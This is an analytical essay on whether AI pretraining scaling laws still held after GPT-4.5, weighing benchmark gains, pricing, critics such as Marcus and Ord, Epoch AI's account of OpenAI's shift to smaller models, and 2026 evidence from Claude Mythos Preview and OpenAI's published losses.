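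A large improvement can be hard to notice when it is spread over many releases. Epoch AI compared GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing. The horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Most people saw only one important model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which was GPT-3.5, so if the gain had been spread evenly, they would have seen two sixfold improvements. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, among others. Counting only those five, an even spread makes each improvement about 1.7-fold.

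Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison has limits. The other benchmarks it chose were prominent at the time and had been hard for the earlier model, so large gains were likely in both periods. It also compared raw percentage points, although going from 90 to 95 percent may be harder than going from 50 to 55. The 25-fold gain is weak evidence about pretraining, because GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was a reasoning model. The gain shows that people can overlook a large total improvement, but not that GPT-4.5 contributed much of it.

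Reasoning models had also raised expectations faster than ordinary models could meet them. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-4.5 could therefore keep up with other models without reasoning and still fall behind the best available. Anyone who switched from o3-mini to GPT-4.5 for mathematics would have gone from a model that scored 87 percent on AIME to one that scored 37 percent.

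Some commenters don't accept that the baseline explains the reaction. The LessWrong reader who found Karpathy's pairs so similar recalled that people quickly found and shared many clear examples of better behaviour when GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out. The GPT-4 examples were often obscure puzzles or facts, but nobody had to appeal to taste. The same reader suggested that a tenfold increase in compute might now feel like a twofold increase used to, which is the weak reading of the 2024 reports. Another commenter, who saw evidence of a slowdown, argued that a big improvement over the original GPT-4 would have stood out no matter how many models came out in between.

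This objection has some force. Karpathy remembers the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as subtle, but companies seem to have noticed it. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that Duolingo, Khan Academy, Stripe and Morgan Stanley all built GPT-4 into their products, while GPT-3.5 had been useful mainly as a proof of concept. The article attributes the later disappointment with GPT-5 to expectations, so its account of GPT-4 isn't an attempt to make newer models look bad.

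Still, both critics and admirers of GPT-4.5 were mostly comparing it with GPT-4o. The proper test would give the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 the same hard questions. The results would reflect two years of progress in post-training as well as changes in pretraining, but they would show whether the total improvement was as hard to see as people said.

### Easy questions and hard documents

Many of the things people ask a chatbot were already easy for GPT-4o. In *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap*, Schwartz found GPT-4o accurate and practical on everyday prompts and adequate at poetry. He told readers not to worry much about whether they used GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Such prompts are near the top of the S-curve that relates loss to scores, where a better model can score only slightly higher.

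According to Kowatek, the software company Box ran a harder test, asking models to extract about 17,000 pieces of information from more than 510 commercial contracts, with one attempt at each document. GPT-4.5's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. With about 33 items per contract, that is roughly six more correct entries in each one, which anyone checking the results would notice. Box designed the test and was about to offer GPT-4.5 to its customers, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation. But a modest improvement per item adds up in long documents with many details.

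Interconnects took the similar view at the time that GPT-4.5 showed scaling still worked, but that its benefits were hard to see day to day.

### Thirty times the price

GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Willison notes that GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times for output. When he asked GPT-4.5 to summarise a long online discussion about itself, the answer took 154 seconds and cost $2.11. The same tokens would have cost about 8 cents at GPT-4o's prices. A simple drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took GPT-4.5 112 seconds.

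Users judge a model partly on price and speed, which scaling laws don't include. An answer of nearly the same quality as another model's looks like a failure if it costs fifteen times as much and takes two minutes. Wired's reviewer, quoted by Investing.com, wrote that GPT-4.5 was very expensive and that only experienced chatbot users might notice its marginal gains.

Mowshowitz thought the complaints about price were mostly misplaced. For a person reading the answers, GPT-4.5 costs little compared with a human expert's time, at about 10 cents for a 700-token answer. He is right about individual questions, but a company that needs millions of answers may not be able to afford it. OpenAI warned at launch that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it might not keep offering the model to developers.

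### Gary Marcus's verdict

On the day of the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called GPT-4.5 "mostly a nothing burger" in *Hot take*. He had long predicted that adding data and compute to language models would stop yielding worthwhile gains. He pointed out that GPT-4.5 still made things up and made silly mistakes, that on some measures it was barely better than the latest Claude, and that it had probably been meant to be GPT-5. He wrote that scaling is "not a physical law" but a hypothesis on which the industry had spent half a trillion dollars, with little to show for it.

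Several of these points are correct. GPT-4.5 still makes things up, and it gets 37 percent of SimpleQA's questions wrong. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that Orion was originally going to be GPT-5, but the model never showed the across-the-board improvement that would have justified the name. Scaling laws are also not physical laws, as Amodei and other defenders accept.

But none of this shows that GPT-4.5 did worse than the scaling laws predicted. The laws did not imply that errors would disappear after another tenfold increase in compute, and the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA was two-fifths lower than GPT-4o's. Marcus compares the model with its promoters' promises, and gives neither its loss nor a trend to compare its scores with. Mowshowitz complained that Marcus had posted too early on release day to have an informed opinion.

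Marcus's conclusion is more cautious than his headline. He allows that pure scaling might only run into "massively diminishing returns" instead of a wall. That outcome is compatible with the scaling laws, because returns diminish under a power law with a floor. Marcus and a defender of premise 2 could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the returns were worth the money.

David Manheim, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, made the related argument that GPT-4.5 was further evidence that straight lines on publicised metrics are not a useful way to measure progress. A good score relative to the trend can't refute this, because Manheim doubts that the trend measures the right thing. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast the arrival of very advanced AI, both said they now expected it later. Lifland thought GPT-4.5 was not much better than GPT-4o, especially at coding,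 for fifteen times the price. Kokotajlo mentioned an apparent slowdown in the gains from pretraining.

Their reaction was reasonable if they had expected the next large pretrained model to be much better in practice, because GPT-4.5 was evidence against that whether or not its loss was on the curve. The coding scores support their reaction more than the other scores do. GPT-4.5 gained only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified. On a programming test by Paul Gauthier that Willison cites, it scored 45 percent, almost double GPT-4o's 23 percent but below DeepSeek V3's 48 percent and o3-mini's 60 percent. GPT-4.5's position on a pretraining trend mattered little in practice to programmers, who could get better results from cheaper models.

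## Why OpenAI turned to smaller models if the law held

OpenAI's conduct is the best argument against the claim that the scaling laws held and only the expectations were wrong. Unlike outsiders, the company knew GPT-4.5's loss and any forecast it had made of that loss. If the model had come out as the scaling laws predicted, one might expect OpenAI to have welcomed the result and trained a larger one. Instead, its staff were reportedly disappointed, and it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within months of the launch. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor.

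### Toby Ord's argument from OpenAI's conduct

Ord made the argument in an online discussion in October 2025 to support his view that loss is on trend but each tenfold increase in compute now brings a smaller practical gain. The argument has four steps.

1. OpenAI knew more about GPT-4.5 than anyone else, so the way it treated the model is evidence of what the model was worth.
2. It treated GPT-4.5 as a disappointment. Staff complained to reporters, and the company barely announced the model and shelved it almost immediately.
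3. Comparing GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4 doesn't help, because later post-training had greatly improved GPT-4. If GPT-4.5 received the same post-training, the extra compute added little. If it didn't, OpenAI chose not to put much effort into its most expensive model, presumably because it didn't think the model was that good.
4. OpenAI didn't turn GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model either, although reasoning versions of the smaller GPT-4o were better in many ways. If GPT-4.5 was too slow or costly for that, these are serious flaws in larger models.

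OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, but it had no comparable formula for how useful customers would find a model. It had also set itself the goal of a model "10x smarter", so it could have got exactly the loss it forecast and still been disappointed.

Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as a disaster. That comparison doesn't show that the scaling law failed, because a model can gain as much from its compute as earlier models did and still perform worse than a competitor's model with better post-training.

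Both halves of the dilemma about post-training are questionable. GPT-4o had better post-training than GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 still beat GPT-4o by wide margins on science and factual questions, so the extra compute probably added something that post-training had not. A company can also neglect a model for reasons other than a low opinion of it, such as a lack of time or chips to improve it.

Ord's point about cost is harder to answer. At launch prices, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would have cost $1.50 with GPT-4.5 and 10 cents with GPT-4o, so a larger model can reach the predicted loss and still be a worse product. This does count against larger models, but part of the problem was the hardware of the time. Vladimir Nesov estimates that the best Nvidia servers available until 2025 had 1.5 terabytes of fast memory each, which made long reasoning practical for models with 1 to 3 trillion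 parameters. The racks that were then starting to arrive have 13.7 terabytes, enough for models with about 7 trillion parameters.

Prices fell too. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5, a 2026 reasoning model whose base model has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, costs $5 and $30.

### The replies to Ord

A commenter who disagreed with Ord argued that if GPT-4.5 had fallen short, some objective test ought to show it. The commenter said that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, which suggested that pretraining was still producing gains as large as before.

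The SWE-bench figure is weak evidence for this. If GPT-4.5's 38 percent was ten times GPT-4's score, GPT-4 scored about 4 percent. But GPT-4o had already reached 31 percent, with pretraining compute that was probably much closer to GPT-4's than to GPT-4.5's. So about 27 of the 34 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 came before the large increase in compute, presumably in large part from better post-training.

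Ord replied that benchmarks are a poor way to compare generations, because models soon master the old ones and researchers move on to harder ones. He recalled that GPT-4 was so capable that people needed new benchmarks, while GPT-4.5's gains seemed to cover about half the range of one. He granted that the evidence was subjective and disputable, but didn't think the burden of proof fell mainly on those who saw a smaller jump. His comparison is fair if GPT-3.5 used about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Even so, people remember the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 differently, and Karpathy found it subtle.

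The commenter also argued that even if pretraining worked as well as ever, OpenAI's money was better spent on reinforcement learning, which was producing gains and which the company had scaled up far less. This is the stronger reply, and Epoch AI had worked out a detailed version of it a month earlier.

### Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5

Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then let developers use far more compute in post-training. According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It was also much cheaper. If a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling post-training costs another $4 million, compared with $400 million for pretraining.

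Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques also let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training produce a model like GPT-4.5. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training give equal performance, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million.

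The dollar amounts are illustrative. In a footnote, Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5 actually cost somewhat less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. It also warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving relies on limited data and varies by benchmark. The saving is unlikely to apply to factual recall, where the small reasoning model o3-mini did far worse than GPT-4.5.

A saving of this size explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 at coding with a cheaper model. According to Epoch AI, the company didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself because it had too little time. Developers have to design and collect practice tasks for reasoning training, then test the training in many experiments. Each experiment takes more time and compute with a larger model, because the model has to work through the tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had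 been waiting for GPT-5 for well over a year. OpenAI therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

The cost of running the model may also have mattered, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then taught a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it.

A shortage of chips also favored smaller models. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips, You told Transformer. He said that tying up so many for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

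OpenAI used less compute for the final training run, but not overall. Epoch AI estimates, based on financial projections reported by The Information, that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Even the comparison between final runs may be incomplete, because a larger model could have written some of the smaller model's training text, and the compute used to train the larger model wouldn't normally be included in the smaller one's total.

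Epoch AI inferred OpenAI's motives from the outside, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It still shows that OpenAI could have had good reasons to train a smaller model even if the return on pretraining had not changed.

### How a method can keep its returns and lose investment

Suppose a company has spent $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in either one adds 12 points to a test score, the rate Denain found for training compute on GPQA Diamond, so each tripling adds 5.7 points. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the return on pretraining had halved.

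| Next step | Extra cost | Points gained | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, from $2 million to $6 million | $4 million | 5.7 | $0.7 million |
| Post-training, from $6 million to $18 million | $12 million | 5.7 | $2.1 million |
| Post-training, from $18 million to $54 million | $36 million | 5.7 | $6.3 million |
| Post-training, from $54 million to $162 million | $108 million | 5.7 | $18.9 million |
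| Pretraining, from $20 million to $60 million | $40 million | 5.7 | $7.0 million |
| The same pretraining step at half the return | $40 million | 2.9 | $14.0 million |

If the company always buys the cheapest points, it triples its post-training spending three times before it spends more on pretraining. The return on pretraining stays the same throughout, and pretraining loses investment only because post-training is cheaper. Pretraining becomes the better choice again once post-training spending reaches $54 million, because the next tripling would cost another $108 million.

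But the company would make the same choices if the return on pretraining had halved. It would still triple post-training three times and then go back to pretraining, because pretraining would cost $14.0 million per point and a fourth tripling would cost $18.9 million per point. Someone who saw only the spending couldn't tell whether the return had fallen. OpenAI's turn to a smaller model is therefore weak evidence for Ord's claim and no evidence against it.

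In the example, the gains from pretraining and post-training are independent. But if a better base model also makes post-training more effective, pretraining is worth more than the table shows, and a company loses more by neglecting it for long.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, similarly wrote that pretraining wasn't dead and was only waiting for reasoning "to catch up to log-linear returns", according to Transformer. Ord, too, thinks scaling up reinforcement learning was an efficient use of compute only because companies started with so little of it. Once a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training compute by 5.5.

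Ord and Epoch AI therefore agreed that the cheap gains would soon run out, but disagreed about what would come next. Ord expected more compute to help mainly by letting models think for longer when people use them. Epoch AI expected companies to return to larger training runs, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably be trained with more compute than GPT-4.5.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, seemed to support Ord. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force" a result without the better methods its rivals had. If so, Grok 4 shows only that scale can't make up for weaker methods.

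### Claude Mythos Preview

The first prominent test in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and offered only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the gains were above its earlier trend and attributes them to factors other than AI speeding up its research.

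Anthropic disclosed very little about how it made the model. Its training data included public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. Anthropic removed duplicates, filtered the text, and gave the model "substantial post-training". Its description of the training doesn't include the number of parameters or tokens, the compute or the loss.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter analysis, tries to measure how much more capable Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6. It uses Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, whose scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. From Anthropic's chart, it estimates that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A gain of eight points would have taken about six months at the earlier pace, but the two models were announced two months apart. Anthropic calculated that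 progress sped up 1.86-fold if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure depends heavily on a single new model.

The newsletter also quotes Anthropic's explanation. The company interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that the advances it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It gave outside reviewers more detail but told the public little, because the details were sensitive. In this explanation, Anthropic doesn't say whether the advances were in pretraining or post-training.

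More specific claims about scale are speculation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected much of the new generation of models' progress to come from larger or better pretraining. He guessed from Anthropic's total compute supply that the company used around 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos. That would be nearly fifty times the estimate for GPT-4 and almost four times the central estimate for GPT-4.5. It would also be earlier than You had expected, since he told Transformer in 2025 that a new pretraining run of that size was unlikely before 2027. Leaks about a new tier of models larger than Opus are consistent with Greenblatt's guess but don't confirm the figure.

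According to the newsletter, the long-term trend in training compute would put a leading model at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. Anthropic's earlier models may have been below that trend, in which case Mythos caught up. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the company's older capability trend. Mythos being unusually large would explain that, but a research advance that Anthropic hadn't yet applied to Opus would explain it equally well.

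Even with an accurate compute figure for Mythos, we couldn't calculate the return per tenfold increase in compute, because Anthropic hasn't published the figure for Opus 4.6 either. If all eight points came from extra compute, and Mythos used three times as much as Opus 4.6, the return was 17 points per tenfold increase. If it used ten times as much, the return was 8 points. The same gain could therefore be used to argue for or against pretraining, depending on the multiple assumed.

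Mythos makes it harder to believe that nothing was left to gain from larger or better base models, but only if Greenblatt is right about the cause. Anthropic's disclosures are also consistent with a breakthrough in post-training.

### OpenAI's return to pretraining

OpenAI provides firmer evidence because it has published losses. Its president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as "a new base" and "a new pre-train", according to *GPT 6*, an online timeline. thezvi says OpenAI's base models began improving again with GPT-5.3.

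*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. A year at the new rate would lower the loss by almost twice as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did.

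Some of that fall in loss only brought OpenAI back to GPT-4.5's level, because base models released after GPT-4.5, such as GPT-5.2's, had a higher loss. The slow period therefore partly reflects OpenAI's decision to release smaller or cheaper base models, and doesn't show the best that pretraining could do. GPT-5.6 Sol and later models probably went beyond GPT-4.5.

These results count against the idea that OpenAI gave up on pretraining because it had stopped working, and they fit Epoch AI's expectation that companies would return to it. But that return is a weaker test than it appears, because in the worked example the company goes back to pretraining even when the gains from it have halved.

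The abilities OpenAI reports at lower losses are more directly relevant to Ord's argument. According to Free Press Journal, the company associates fluent conversation with a loss of about 0.99, productive chain-of-thought reasoning with about 0.91, and transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity with losses below 0.8. If lower loss caused those abilities, a given fall in loss has not become less valuable. Raschka is likewise fascinated by how well loss still tracks the performance people perceive.

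The relationship between loss and capability is much weaker than these examples suggest. The base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, yet GPT-5.2 is far more capable. thezvi doubts that the lower loss caused the leap in mathematics, since post-training and everything else were improving over the same period.

Ord's claim is also about compute, and a valuable fall in loss can require a great deal of it. On the illustrative curve used earlier for OpenAI's code, with a floor of 0.60 and an exponent of 0.100, lowering the loss from 0.84 to 0.76 takes (0.24/0.16)¹⁰, or about 58 times the effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is well over half the increase from one whole-numbered GPT to the next. The mathematical results could therefore be as impressive as OpenAI says without showing that a tenfold increase in compute is as valuable as it used to be.

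### Separating pretraining from everything else

Neither company has published training compute for its new models, and both changed their post-training as they improved their base models, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The same problem arose in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but companies began using more reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer within the same few months. On one coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration, perhaps because recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions.

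By 2026 AI systems were also helping to do the research. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI doing research. METR's conclusion covers a longer period than Anthropic's statement about Mythos, so the two don't necessarily conflict. AI could have helped with pretraining, post-training or both, and Anthropic redacted some findings that might have clarified which.

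Publishing the loss of Mythos's base model would at least show whether that model had improved as much as Mythos's scores. thezvi has called on Anthropic to do this, but notes that securities law may make it difficult until 14 December 2026, when the quiet period after the company's stock-market listing ends.

Measuring the value of pretraining itself would take a controlled comparison. OpenAI could give the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 the same current reasoning training and the same thinking time, then test both on the same difficult tasks. GPT-4.5's lead would show the combined gain from about thirteen times the compute and two years of better pretraining methods. Repeating the comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would show whether the previous step had brought a larger gain.
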